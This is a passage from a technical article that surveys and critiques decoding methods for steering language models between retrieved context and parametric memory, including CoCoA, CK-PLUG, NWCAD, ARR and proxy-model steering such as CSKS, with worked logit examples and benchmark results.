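- the Rényi divergence, $D=-2\log\sum_y\sqrt{p_{\text{pri}}(y)\,p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}$ at their setting, which is more sensitive to unlikely tokens
- the entropy gap, $\Delta H=H(p_{\text{pri}})-H(p_{\text{ctx}})$
- the margin $m$ between the two most likely tokens with the passage

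At the recommended settings, their formula for the weight on the context simplifies to

$$\lambda=\sigma(5\log m-D-\Delta H)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula has a problem. Khandelwal and colleagues describe a weight that rises with conflict, but the minus signs make it fall.

CoCoA's results don't fit the formula either. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, CoCoA should only blend the two runs, which would normally produce fewer answers from the passage than ordinary decoding. Yet Llama-3-70B gave the passage's answer on 80.8% of NQ-Swap questions, up from 51.6%. Even fixing λ at 0.5, an equal blend, raised Llama-3-8B's score from 47.8% to 62.5%.

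Jiang and colleagues found a likely explanation in CoCoA's released code. It adds a separate CAD-style contrast and by default fixes λ at 0.5, which makes τ 1.5. The result is CAD with α = 0.5. In their tests, CoCoA and CAD had identical scores throughout on Llama-2-13B but differed on other models. It is therefore hard to credit CoCoA's gains to its confidence signals.

Tao and Agrawal also found that the code's default settings keep the model from stopping early. Letting Llama-3.1-8B stop early raised CoCoA's accuracy with distracting passages from 17.6% to 64.6%.

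### CK-PLUG: one setting for both directions

The methods so far choose the strength themselves, and the operator has no simple way to ask for more memory or more context. CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), provides a control for this, but applies it only to tokens where it detects a conflict. It works as follows:

1. Run the model with and without the passage, and compute the entropy of each distribution.
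2. Subtract to get the Confidence Gain:

$$CG=H(p_{\text{pri}})-H(p_{\text{ctx}})$$

3. If CG is zero or positive, the passage has not made the model less certain. Pick the token by ordinary decoding with the passage.
4. If CG is negative, treat the token as a conflict and score each candidate by

$$F(y)=\alpha\log p_{\text{pri}}(y)+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{pri}}(y)}$$

5. Exclude every candidate that does not rank near the top on at least one of the two terms, and apply softmax to the rest.

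Here a higher α favours memory, the opposite of CAD's convention. At α = 1 the score depends only on memory, and at α = 0 it depends only on the change made by the passage. At α = 0.5 the memory terms cancel and leave $\tfrac12\log p_{\text{ctx}}$, which ranks the candidates exactly as ordinary decoding does. For choosing the top token, α corresponds to τ = (1 − α)/α, so raising α from 0 to 1 shifts decoding from unlimited contrast to memory alone.

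When Paris leads by 2 with the passage, the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.53 bits. CG is therefore −0.47, so CK-PLUG adjusts the prediction, and the answer becomes Lyon for any α below 0.375. When Lyon leads by 3, CG is −0.22, and an α above about 0.62 restores Paris. But when Lyon leads by 6, the model is slightly more certain than it was without the passage. CG is then positive, so CK-PLUG changes nothing and the answer stays Lyon at every α.

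The main test used Natural Questions with false statements inserted into the passages. It measured memory recall, which is the same as the memorisation ratio, the share of memory answers among all answers that match either source. On Llama-3-8B, memory recall ranged from 9.9% at α = 0 to 71.9% at α = 1. The abstract compares this with a baseline of 42.1%, but in the detailed results 42.1% is the score for α = 0.5, and ordinary decoding scores 43.5%. The two should be close, since α = 0.5 leaves the ranking unchanged. On the other three models, memory recall was between 9.0% and 17.2% at α = 0 and between 63.2% and 72.2% at α = 1.

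So the control works in both directions, but not completely. At α = 1, Llama-3-8B still answered 22.5% of the questions with the false answer from the passage. A model answering from memory would rarely come up with the inserted name, so most of these cases are probably conflicts that Confidence Gain missed. *Parameters vs. Context* also measured entropy directly at the answer tokens. False passages raised entropy and supporting passages lowered it, but in some comparisons the rise was slight.

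CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, as the passage run's share of the total entropy:

$$\alpha=\frac{H(p_{\text{ctx}})}{H(p_{\text{pri}})+H(p_{\text{ctx}})}$$

CK-PLUG intervenes only where $H(p_{\text{ctx}})$ is the larger of the two, so this α is always above 0.5 and the automatic mode can move the model only towards memory. On six tasks with retrieved Wikipedia text, its effect on Llama-3-8B's scores ranged from a gain of 3.6 points on HotpotQA to a loss of 0.3 points on the fact-checking set FEVER.

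### Falling back on memory when the passage adds nothing

Blending always changes the probabilities a little, and a small change can be enough to lose a correct answer. Tao and Agrawal's No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding (NWCAD) instead picks one run for each token:

1. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.3, and the top token without the passage leads the second by at least 30 percentage points, use the run without the passage.
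2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 5 percentage points, use the run with the passage.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

When the first rule applies to every token, the model gives exactly the answer it would have given without the passage. One of Tao and Agrawal's examples is the question of when the US normalised relations with China. The passage mentions a major announcement in 1978, and ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all produce 1978. NWCAD keeps the correct answer, January 1, 1979.

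The guarantee covers only the tokens that the first rule catches. Tao and Agrawal tested it on questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly and confidently without a passage. With passages that merely restated the answer, NWCAD kept 97.4% of the correct answers. With distracting passages, they report both 79.4% and 89.4% for the same settings, so NWCAD lost at least a tenth of the answers it should have protected. Tao and Agrawal had also tuned the thresholds on these same questions.

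It is unclear how much NWCAD helps on the full set of distractor questions, which includes ones the model got wrong from memory. On three models, it beat ordinary decoding with the passage by 6 to 30 points when scored by exact match, but by only 1 to 4 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The largest gain, on Llama-3.1-8B, is the least certain, because NWCAD's score there is 66.0% in the main results but about 30% in the experiments on thresholds.

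Tao and Agrawal tested stricter protection by raising the divergence limit from 0.3 to 0.5, using the first rule without the contrastive fallback. The share of correct answers that survived a distracting passage rose from 87.6% to 94.4%, but accuracy with helpful passages fell from 83.3% to 45.5%.

NWCAD's accuracy depends mostly on choosing the right run for each token, and the contrast itself matters little. With distracting passages, NWCAD took 74% of tokens from the run without the passage, 24% from the run with it, and 2% from the contrastive method. In small samples of 100 questions, removing the contrastive step changed accuracy by at most one point.

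### Choosing a side by confidence

NWCAD uses memory only where the two runs largely agree. It has no defence against a false passage that clearly changes the model's prediction. Jiang and colleagues designed their conflict-aware decoder, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), for that situation as well. It compares the probability of the top token in each run and moves towards the run that is more confident:

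$$\tau=\begin{cases}1+\mathrm{JSD} & \text{if } \max p_{\text{ctx}}>\max p_{\text{pri}}\\[2pt] 1-\mathrm{JSD} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The size of the step depends on the divergence, and its direction on the comparison. When Lyon leads by 3, the model gives Lyon a probability of 95% with the passage and Paris 99% without it, so τ drops to 0.17 and the answer changes back to Paris.

Jiang and colleagues also tested fixed values of τ on TriState-Bench, which starts from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with three phrasings of a question, a correct passage, and a passage in which they replaced the answer with another of the same type. They first ask the model all three questions without a passage, and drop the fact if it answers only some of them correctly. The remaining facts supply 400 questions for each of three conditions: correction (only the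 passage is right), resistance (only the model's memory is right) and agreement (both are right).

The table gives exact-match percentages for base models, first with ordinary decoding and then with ARR. The last column shows their scores on the resistance questions without the false passage.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Resistance questions, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
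| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 | 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 94.3 |

CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all scored below 3.5% on resistance. ARR scored much higher, with little loss in correction. It also beat a fixed blend at τ = 0.75 on both correction and resistance for all four models, which is good evidence that adjusting τ for each token is worthwhile. But its resistance scores were only about a fifth to a third of what the models scored without the false passage.

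### Where confidence points to the wrong source

ACD, the automatic mode of CK-PLUG and ARR all assume that the more confident run is more likely to be right. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama-2-7B. They compared questions that the model could answer from memory but that came with a noisy passage to questions that it could not answer from memory but that came with a good one. When one question of each kind is picked at random, ACD's weight at the first token is higher for the question with the good passage 73–80% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance.

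So confidence is informative when a search returns a passage that doesn't answer the question. The model has nothing definite to copy, and its uncertainty tends to rise. But when a false passage states an answer plainly, the model copies it as confidently as it would a true one. The invented cases show how this affects τ and the resulting answer, which are given in each cell.

| Method | Paris leads by 2 with the passage | Lyon leads by 3 | Lyon leads by 6 |
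|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, α = 1 | 2, Lyon | 2, Lyon | 2, Lyon |
| COIECD | 1, Paris | 1, Lyon | 1, Lyon |
| ACD | 0.10, Paris | 0.17, Paris | 0.70, Lyon |
| AdaCAD | 1.05, Paris | 1.83, Lyon | 1.96, Lyon |
| CoCoA, default code | 1.5, Paris | 1.5, Lyon | 1.5, Lyon |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | 0.11, Paris | 0.21, Paris | 1, Lyon |
| NWCAD | 0, Paris | 1, Lyon | 1, Lyon |
| ARR | 0.95, Paris | 0.17, Paris | 1.96, Lyon |

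Every method outputs Lyon in the last column, even if the passage is a hoax. ARR also switches abruptly when Lyon's lead with the passage crosses 5 logits. Just below 5, τ is about 0.06, which is nearly pure memory, and just above 5, τ is about 1.94, which is nearly full CAD. The false passages in TriState-Bench are substitution conflicts. Coherent conflicts, in which a whole passage supports the false answer, would probably make models even more confident.

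A model's confidence in its memory can also mislead, because the memory may be false or out of date. On the chat version of Llama-2-13B, ARR raised the resistance score by 10.5 points but lowered the correction score by 17.8, and the overall TriState-Bench score fell from 50.2% to 44.2%. On Natural Questions, where the passages are reliable, ARR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate does not account for a source's reliability or whether the evidence is consistent.

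## How two small proxy models steer a large one

The contrastive methods get their signal by comparing the target model's predictions with and without the passage. If the target largely ignores the passage, the two predictions barely differ and the signal is weak. Proxy steering instead uses two small models, one that follows the passage and one that relies on memory, and adds the difference between their logits to the target's logits.

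### From toxic comments to proxy-tuning

Researchers first used this arithmetic to control tone. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing abusive text. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model, the expert, on harmless online comments and another, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. All three models read the same text, and the next token comes from

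$$\tilde p(y)=\mathrm{softmax}\left[z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})\right]_y$$

where $z$ holds the logits of the original GPT-2, $z^{+}$ those of the expert and $z^{-}$ those of the anti-expert. Written with probabilities, the rule is

$$\tilde p(y)\propto p(y)\left(\frac{p^{+}(y)}{p^{-}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This looks like CAD, but the ratio compares two models reading the same text, where CAD compares one model reading two different texts.

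GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52.0% of harmless prompts. Steering at α = 2 cut this to 12.8% with proxies the same size as the target and to 11.8% with the smallest GPT-2 as the proxies. The proxies needed only about 650 toxic comments, or three minutes of training on one graphics card, to match the best earlier method.

One pair of proxies can steer in either direction. Liu and colleagues trained a second pair on positive and negative film reviews, about 4,000 of each. Without steering, 50.0% of GPT-2's continuations of neutral prompts were positive. The share rose to 94.5% at α = 3.2 and fell to 3.8% at α = −3.2.

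Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, gave a reason to expect that such differences carry over from small models to large ones. The probabilities of any fine-tuned model equal those of its base model multiplied by a ratio:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)=p_{\text{base}}(y)\times\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

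The ratio contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Mitchell and colleagues computed it with two small models, then multiplied a large base model's predictions by it to approximate fine-tuning the large model.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same arithmetic on standard benchmarks and named it proxy-tuning. They added the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B to the base version of Llama-2-70B, which raised the larger model's score on school maths problems from 9.6% to 32.0%. The small chat model scored 23.0% alone, and the 70B chat model, which Meta had fine-tuned directly, scored 51.8%. Averaged over five tests, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat versions of the 70B model.

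The steered large model can also do worse than the small tuned model alone. With a 7B model trained on code as the expert, the steered 13B model solved 65.7% of programming problems within ten attempts, while the 7B expert solved 68.9%.

*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same formula and states that it is exact only if fine-tuning the large model would change its logits by a fixed multiple of the difference between the small models' logits. Otherwise it is an approximation, and its quality has to be tested for each use.

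### How CSKS makes its two proxies

*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) applies the formula to context and memory. Its method, CSKS, uses a positive model P, tuned to follow the context, and a negative model N, tuned to follow memory. Both are about a tenth of the target's size. They are tuned from Llama-3-8B when the target is Llama-3-70B, and from Qwen2.5-7B when it is Qwen2.5-72B.

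CSKS does not avoid fine-tuning. It moves the fine-tuning from the target to the proxies, where it costs much less.

The training questions come from ECQA, a collection of common-sense questions with five answer options each. Wang and colleagues built 7,568 examples for each proxy as follows:

1. Choose a wrong option for the passage to support. For P, take the one least related to the right answer, and for N the one most related to it.
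2. Have a GPT model write a passage in favour of that option. P gets a short, simple passage and N a long, detailed one.
3. Have the GPT model write an explanation. For P it explains why the chosen option is right, and for N why it is wrong.
4. Fine-tune P to give the passage's answer and N to give the original right answer, each with its explanation.

Here is what the two kinds of example might look like for an invented question, "Where do people keep fresh milk?"

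| | Example for P | Example for N |
|---|---|---|
| Option the passage supports | Library | Cellar |
| Passage | One sentence placing milk in libraries | Several paragraphs on the merits of cellars |
| Answer to learn | Library | Refrigerator |

P thus learns to accept an absurd answer on thin evidence, and N learns to reject a plausible one despite a detailed case for it. This was presumably meant to make the two models react as differently as possible to the same passage. On PopQA questions with false passages, the Llama version of P gave the passage's answer far more often than the Llama version of N, as intended.

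Every passage in both training sets supports a wrong answer. Neither set includes passages that correct an outdated memory or have nothing to do with the question, so the proxies aren't trained to distinguish reliable passages from unreliable ones or to ignore irrelevant ones. P is also trained only on short passages and N only on long ones, so the difference between them may depend partly on passage length.

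### The steering rule

At each step the target L and both proxies read the question, the context and the answer so far. CSKS then picks the next token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left[L+\alpha\,(P-N)\right]$$

where the letters stand for the three models' logits. A positive α favours the context, as in CAD, and a negative α favours memory. No model runs without the passage.

In the example below, the passage again claims that the capital of France is Lyon. The logits are invented, and all other tokens have negligible probability.

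| | Paris | Lyon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target L | 4 | 2 | |
| Positive proxy P | 1 | 3 | |
| Negative proxy N | 3 | 1 | |
| Difference P − N | −2 | 2 | |
| α = −0.5 | 5 | 1 | Paris, 98% |
| α = 0 | 4 | 2 | Paris, 88% |
| α = 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| α = 1 | 2 | 4 | Lyon, 88% |
| α = 2 | 0 | 6 | Lyon, 99.8% |

Paris leads by 2 − 4α, so the answer flips at α = 0.5. In general, if $\ell_L$, $\ell_P$ and $\ell_N$ are the leads of Paris over Lyon in the three models, and N favours Paris more than P does, the flip comes at

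$$\alpha^*=\frac{\ell_L}{\ell_N-\ell_P}$$

If the passage had said Paris, both proxies would probably have favoured Paris by similar margins. P − N would then be close to zero for both answers, and CSKS would change little. The same holds for words such as "the capital is", which a model would write whether it followed the passage or its memory. CSKS therefore roughly detects conflicts between the passage and memory, but it also transfers any other difference between the proxies to the target, such as a preferred way of opening a reply.

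One reason to tune both proxies, P and N, is that subtracting N from P then largely cancels habits they both learned, such as adding an explanation. If N were the original small model, as in proxy-tuning, P − N would include everything P learned from its training. Liu and colleagues used similar reasoning in DExperts, where the expert and anti-expert learned from the same kind of online comments. When Wang and colleagues tried CSKS with an untuned N, it steered less strongly than the full method.

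### What happens as α grows

Write $D$ for the difference P − N. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}=(L_a-L_b)+\alpha\,(D_a-D_b)$$

The target contributes only the first term, which stays the same whatever α is. The second term grows in proportion to α. Let $a$ be the token with the highest $D$. It beats another token $b$ as soon as

$$\alpha>\frac{L_b-L_a}{D_a-D_b}$$

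Once α is above this threshold for every other token, the choice depends only on P − N and no longer on the large model's knowledge. The probability of $a$ approaches 100% as α rises further. For large negative α, the same happens with the token that has the lowest $D$.

The token with the highest $D$ may be one that none of the three models would choose. Suppose the vocabulary in the example also has a nonsense token with a logit of −6 in the target, −5 in P and −10 in N. Both proxies assign it a very low probability, but N's is much lower, so its $D$ is 5, compared with 2 for Lyon. At α = 1 it scores −1, too low to be chosen. At α = 3 it scores 9 and Lyon scores 8, so the model outputs the nonsense token.

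DExperts guards against this by keeping only the target's most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, before it adds the proxies' difference. In the example, this filter removes the nonsense token but keeps Lyon, because Paris has only 88%. If the target gave Paris more than 90%, the filter would remove Lyon too, and no value of α could make the model choose it. The filter therefore blocks steering where the target is most certain. The CSKS rule has no such filter.

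Another problem with a large negative α is that it promotes the small models' memory, not the target's. Suppose a passage claims that the capital of Australia is Melbourne. Without the passage, the target would correctly answer Canberra, and the small models would wrongly answer Sydney. With the passage, the target tends to answer Melbourne. The logits in this example are again invented.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
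|---|---|---|---|
| Target L | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Positive proxy P | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Negative proxy N | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| α = −0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| α = −2 | 6 | 8 | −1 |

At α = −0.5, the steering makes Melbourne unlikely enough that the target answers from its own memory. At α = −2, the output is Sydney, which was never the target's top answer. Blending the target's two runs avoids this problem, because the run without the passage reflects the target's own memory. Proxies are therefore riskier for steering towards memory on obscure facts, which large models are more likely than small ones to have memorised.

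### Why an outside signal may work where self-contrast fails

The target in the Paris example has the same logits as in the earlier hard case for CAD. CAD needed an α above 4 there because the passage changed the gap between the two answers by only 0.5. The proxies change the gap by 4 for each unit of α, so an α just above 0.5 is enough.

The proxies' numbers are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. CAD can only amplify the effect that the passage already has on the target, whereas the size of P − N depends on how the proxies were trained. A small model is also easier to train to follow or resist a passage. Wang and colleagues call large models "stubborn" and argue that the signal from contrasting such a model with itself is often too weak to overcome its memory. In their tests, CAD helped an 8B Llama model follow the passage but did not help the 70B version.

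Size cannot be the whole explanation, since CAD considerably strengthened context-following in Qwen2.5-72B in the same tests. The two methods are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues used the same α for both, but the same α does not steer equally strongly with both methods. In the invented example, one unit of α has eight times as much effect in CSKS as in CAD. Some of CSKS's advantage may therefore come from stronger steering. Raising α in CAD to compensate would also amplify its accidental differences.

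One weakness of the outside signal is that it doesn't depend on how certain the target model is, or on whether the target's memory is better than the proxies'. The proxies add the same numbers to the target's logits whether it is nearly certain or undecided.

### Matching the vocabularies

Adding logits only makes sense if each position in the list stands for the same token in all three models. If position 5,000 means "Lyon" in the target and "apple" in the proxies, the rule promotes the wrong word. The proxies must therefore share the target's vocabulary, though they need not come from its model family. In practice they often do, and Wang and colleagues used same-family proxies for all their open models.

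One workaround is to match each token with the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* to transfer step-by-step reasoning from a small Qwen model to large models from three other families. Accuracy on a maths test improved for all three, by up to 25.9 percentage points. The matching happens once, before the models run, so it adds no delay.

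Another is to give up tokens and work with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, which are the same for every model. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, convert a token model into a byte model in three steps:

1. List the token sequences that spell out the text so far, allowing the last token to run past its end. Leave out sequences that the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce.
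2. Get the model's probability for each sequence.
3. Group the sequences by the next byte they imply, and add up the probabilities in each group.

If the answer so far is "Ly", for example, the tokens "Lyon" and "Lyons" both count towards the byte "o", and the token "Lydia" counts towards "d". After this conversion, proxy-tuning can combine the three models' predictions for the next byte, even if the models split words into tokens differently.

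Hayase and colleagues steered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B, an Allen Institute for AI model that uses a different tokenizer. This raised Llama's score on school maths problems from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the tuned OLMo2-1B alone scored 51.9%. They did not test byte-level steering on knowledge conflicts, but nothing in the conversion is specific to maths.

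The conversion works only with byte-pair encoding tokenizers, which most current open models use. It also slows generation. An English token averages about 4.5 characters, so generating text byte by byte takes roughly 4.5 times as many steps.

### Steering a closed model through its top tokens

Some providers keep a model's weights private but return the log-probabilities of its most likely next tokens. An operator can then add α(P − N) to each of these log-probabilities and choose the next token from the adjusted list. Liu and colleagues did this in 2021 with a small version of GPT-3, whose interface returned the 100 most likely tokens. The method reduced toxicity about as much as it did with GPT-2.

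GPT-3.5's interface returned only the top five tokens. Wang and colleagues reweighted those five with Llama and Qwen proxies, and the model gave the passage's answer more often as α rose. The test suited the method because each question offered two labeled options, one from memory and one from the passage. Both labels are likely to be among the top five tokens, and a label is easy to match across vocabularies. With an open question, the five tokens might not include Lyon.

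Liu and colleagues ran into a further limit when they used proxy-tuning to update GPT-3.5 on recent news. The interface could not continue a partial reply, so they could steer only single-token answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small tuned model scored 37.2% by itself. For 1.8% of the questions, none of the four options appeared among the five tokens.

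### What three models cost to run

Each new token requires one pass through the target and one through each proxy. With a 70B target and two 8B proxies, this takes about 23% more arithmetic than running the target alone. The proxies also process the passage, which CAD's second run omits. CAD therefore takes less compute for short answers about long passages, while the proxies take less for long answers to short prompts.

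The delay can be much larger than the extra computation alone would cause. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning with 7B proxies took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary tuned model at 70B, and 2.4 times as long at 13B. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. Running them at the same time on three graphics cards brought the speed close to that of an ordinary tuned model on one card. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo et al., 2025) used similar scheduling for models that read images, and made steering up to 38 times faster than in earlier public code.

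Smaller proxies need less memory and computation. Zhang and colleagues steered a 32B model with two 1.5B models, and all three fitted on the two graphics cards used for the 32B model alone. Even with the models running one at a time, speed fell only from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Wang and colleagues found that, with CSKS, 3B proxies steered a 72B model about as well as 7B proxies did.

Mitchell and colleagues had the small tuned model draft several tokens at a time. The large model then checked the whole block in one pass, and the system kept the tokens before the first one that the combined formula would have chosen differently. The small model and the combined formula agreed on most tokens, so generation was almost 2.5 times as fast, with no change in the output. An operator could probably use P to draft tokens when steering towards the context, and N when steering towards memory.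 The speedup would be smaller wherever the large model's knowledge often changes which token is chosen.

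## What proxy steering achieves and what it costs

CSKS runs two extra models for every token, so it is worth using only if it controls the target better than simpler methods. Wang and colleagues compared it with CAD, COIECD and a plain instruction to follow the passage. They also measured how steering affects the target's other abilities.

### A test built from false passages

The questions come from PopQA and from MuSiQue, a collection whose questions require combining several facts. Wang and colleagues turned them into knowledge conflicts in five steps:

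1. Ask the target each question without a passage, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini invent a false answer, either of the same type as the true one or of a completely different type.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write a passage in support of the false answer, either one sentence or a whole paragraph.
4. Count how often the subject of the question appears in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte text collection, as a rough measure of how familiar the target is with it.
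5. Show the target the passage and the question with two options, the true answer and the false one.

One example in the prompts asks for the capital of Afghanistan. The false answer of the same type as the correct one is Kandahar, and the false answer of a different type is Michael Jackson. The two types are about equally common, so about half of the test measures whether a model will accept an absurd claim because it appears in the passage.

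Picking the false answer counts as correct. Each question also has a difficulty $D$, which is the sum of three ranks. A same-type answer ranks 1 and an absurd one 2, a one-sentence passage ranks 1 and a paragraph 2, and the subject ranks from 1 (rare) to 3 (common). The Sensitivity Score is the share of the total difficulty that the target earns:

$$S=100\times\frac{\sum_{i\in C}D_i}{\sum_{i\in Q}D_i}$$

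Here $Q$ is the set of all questions, and $C$ is the set on which the target picked the passage's answer. Suppose a test has two questions, with difficulties 3 and 7. A model that follows the passage only on the first question scores 30, and one that follows it only on the second scores 70, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

Since the target model could already answer every question correctly, a higher score means it replaced more true answers with false ones. The score therefore measures control over the model, not whether that control improves its answers.

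### How CSKS compares with the alternatives

Wang and colleagues copied CAD's setting of α for CSKS, which is 1 for question answering, rather than tuning it. The table gives Sensitivity Scores for the instruction-tuned versions of three models. The third, Google's Gemma-2-27B, used 2B proxies.

| Method | Llama-3-70B, MuSiQue | Llama-3-70B, PopQA | Qwen2.5-72B, MuSiQue | Qwen2.5-72B, PopQA | Gemma-2-27B, MuSiQue | Gemma-2-27B, PopQA |
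|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.1 | 34.3 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 53.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 54.6 | 66.6 | 76.3 |
| CAD | 37.0 | 32.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 75.4 |
| COIECD | 38.4 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 60.4 | 66.4 |
| CSKS, untuned negative proxy | 54.0 | 54.1 | 72.5 | 71.8 | – | – |
| CSKS | 66.7 | 66.2 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 80.8 | 80.5 |

CSKS has the highest score in every column, and its lead is largest on Qwen. On PopQA, the instruction alone achieved almost three quarters of CSKS's gain with Llama and Gemma, but less than a quarter with Qwen. An operator would probably try the instruction first, since it needs no extra models. Wang and colleagues did not test CSKS and the instruction together.

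CSKS also scores lower than other methods in some of the finer comparisons. When the false answer was of the same type as the true one, Llama picked it on 73.0% of PopQA questions with the instruction and 69.8% with CSKS. With one-sentence passages on PopQA, Gemma picked the false answer 88.5% of the time with CAD, 85.2% with the instruction and 84.8% with CSKS.

The tuned negative proxy accounts for much of the effect. Replacing it with the original small model lowered scores by 12 to 13 points on Llama and 17 to 20 on Qwen. On Llama, this version was barely better than the instruction on MuSiQue and worse on PopQA. So an operator who tunes only the positive proxy to reduce training may gain little over a prompt.

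Wang and colleagues also tried IRCAN, which finds and strengthens the neurons in the target's MLPs that respond most to the context. It had very little effect on Llama-3-8B and needed much more computation than the other methods, so they left it out of the tests on large models.

### Which conflicts CSKS resolves

The next table breaks down the MuSiQue results, giving the percentage of questions on which the target picked the passage's answer, first without steering and then with CSKS.

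| Questions | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| False answer of the same type | 64.9 → 78.1 | 69.9 → 94.9 |
| Absurd false answer | 20.2 → 60.4 | 23.7 → 85.1 |
| One-sentence passage | 55.1 → 80.0 | 57.3 → 90.4 |
| Paragraph | 30.0 → 58.5 | 36.3 → 89.6 |
| Rare subject | 49.4 → 75.3 | 53.0 → 93.5 |
| Medium subject | 42.6 → 65.8 | 47.5 → 85.9 |
| Common subject | 35.7 → 66.7 | 40.0 → 90.5 |

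Most of the improvement from CSKS comes from making the models accept absurd answers. Without steering, both models already accepted most of the plausible answers and rejected more than three quarters of the absurd ones. For most uses, it is good that a model rejects "The capital of Afghanistan is Michael Jackson", because such a claim is a sign that something is wrong with the passage. CSKS largely removes this behaviour. Most real updates, such as a new office-holder or a revised dosage, are more like the plausible answers, for which the gains were 13 and 25 points.

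The unsteered models followed paragraphs less often than single sentences. This is surprising, because Li and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma-2b, and in Xie and colleagues' tests GPT-4 almost always followed coherent passages that contradicted its memory. The difference may come from how the passages were made. To get short passages, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for "facts in a parallel world", and one of their sample sentences mentions an Olympic Games held where giraffes can fly. A paragraph supporting an absurd answer has room for more signs that it is fiction, which may make the model less likely to follow it.

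Without steering, both models followed the passage less often when the subject was common. CSKS narrowed this gap and, for Qwen on PopQA, reversed it. With steering, Qwen followed the passage on 88.5% of questions about rare subjects and 94.7% of those about common ones. Wang and colleagues see this as removing a bias learned in training. But models tend to be more reliable about common subjects, so it is useful for them to follow the passage somewhat less often on those.

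### Are large models stubborn?

The stubbornness that Wang and colleagues attribute to large models doesn't explain CAD's results in the table. CAD lowered Llama-3-70B's score on MuSiQue by 1.1 points but raised that of Qwen2.5-72B, a slightly larger model, by 25.1. On Gemma-2-27B it added 8.9. If size made self-contrast ineffective, CAD should have changed Qwen's score no more than Llama's.

CAD does work on the same instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B in a test by Wang and colleagues, who developed AdaCAD. They used NQ-Swap, where the model answers in its own words. With CAD, it answered from the passage 66.4% of the time, up from 59.2%. The 8B version gained more, rising from 60.9% to 71.2%. CAD's failure in the CSKS tests therefore seems to depend on the combination of this model and that kind of question. Perhaps the passage shifts the model's preference less when the prompt lists both options,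 though neither team tested that.

A fair comparison of CAD and CSKS would also need to hold their side effects equal, but Wang and colleagues measured damage to other abilities only for CSKS. CAD at a higher α might match CSKS on Qwen with similar damage.

### Turning α up and down

The central claim for CSKS is that α gives continuous control over steering. On MuSiQue, Wang and colleagues report that Llama's Sensitivity Score rises steadily with positive α, "from 4.32 to 39.80". These figures must be gains, because Llama already scores 38.1 without steering. The score therefore rises from about 42 at the smallest positive α to about 78 at the largest.

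At α = −2, which favours memory, Llama's score fell by 15.9 points to about 22, and Qwen's fell by 32.8 points to about 10. Llama is therefore much easier to push towards the context than towards memory. Even at the strongest negative setting, it picked a false answer on a substantial share of the questions.

The curve is smooth because it averages over many questions. For any one question, the model picks one option until α crosses a threshold and the other option after that. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 changes only the answers whose thresholds lie between those values, and the operator doesn't know in advance which those are. So α controls how often the model follows passages across a large set of questions, but knowing its value does little to predict any one answer.

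Steering towards memory also has an advantage in this test that it would lack in practice, because the test allows only two answers. In the example about Australia's capital, these are Canberra and Melbourne, so the small models' mistaken memory of Sydney can't appear as an answer. The negative proxy helps as long as it gives the true answer a higher probability than the passage's answer, even if it couldn't have recalled the true answer itself.

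### Disputed facts, small proxies and a closed model

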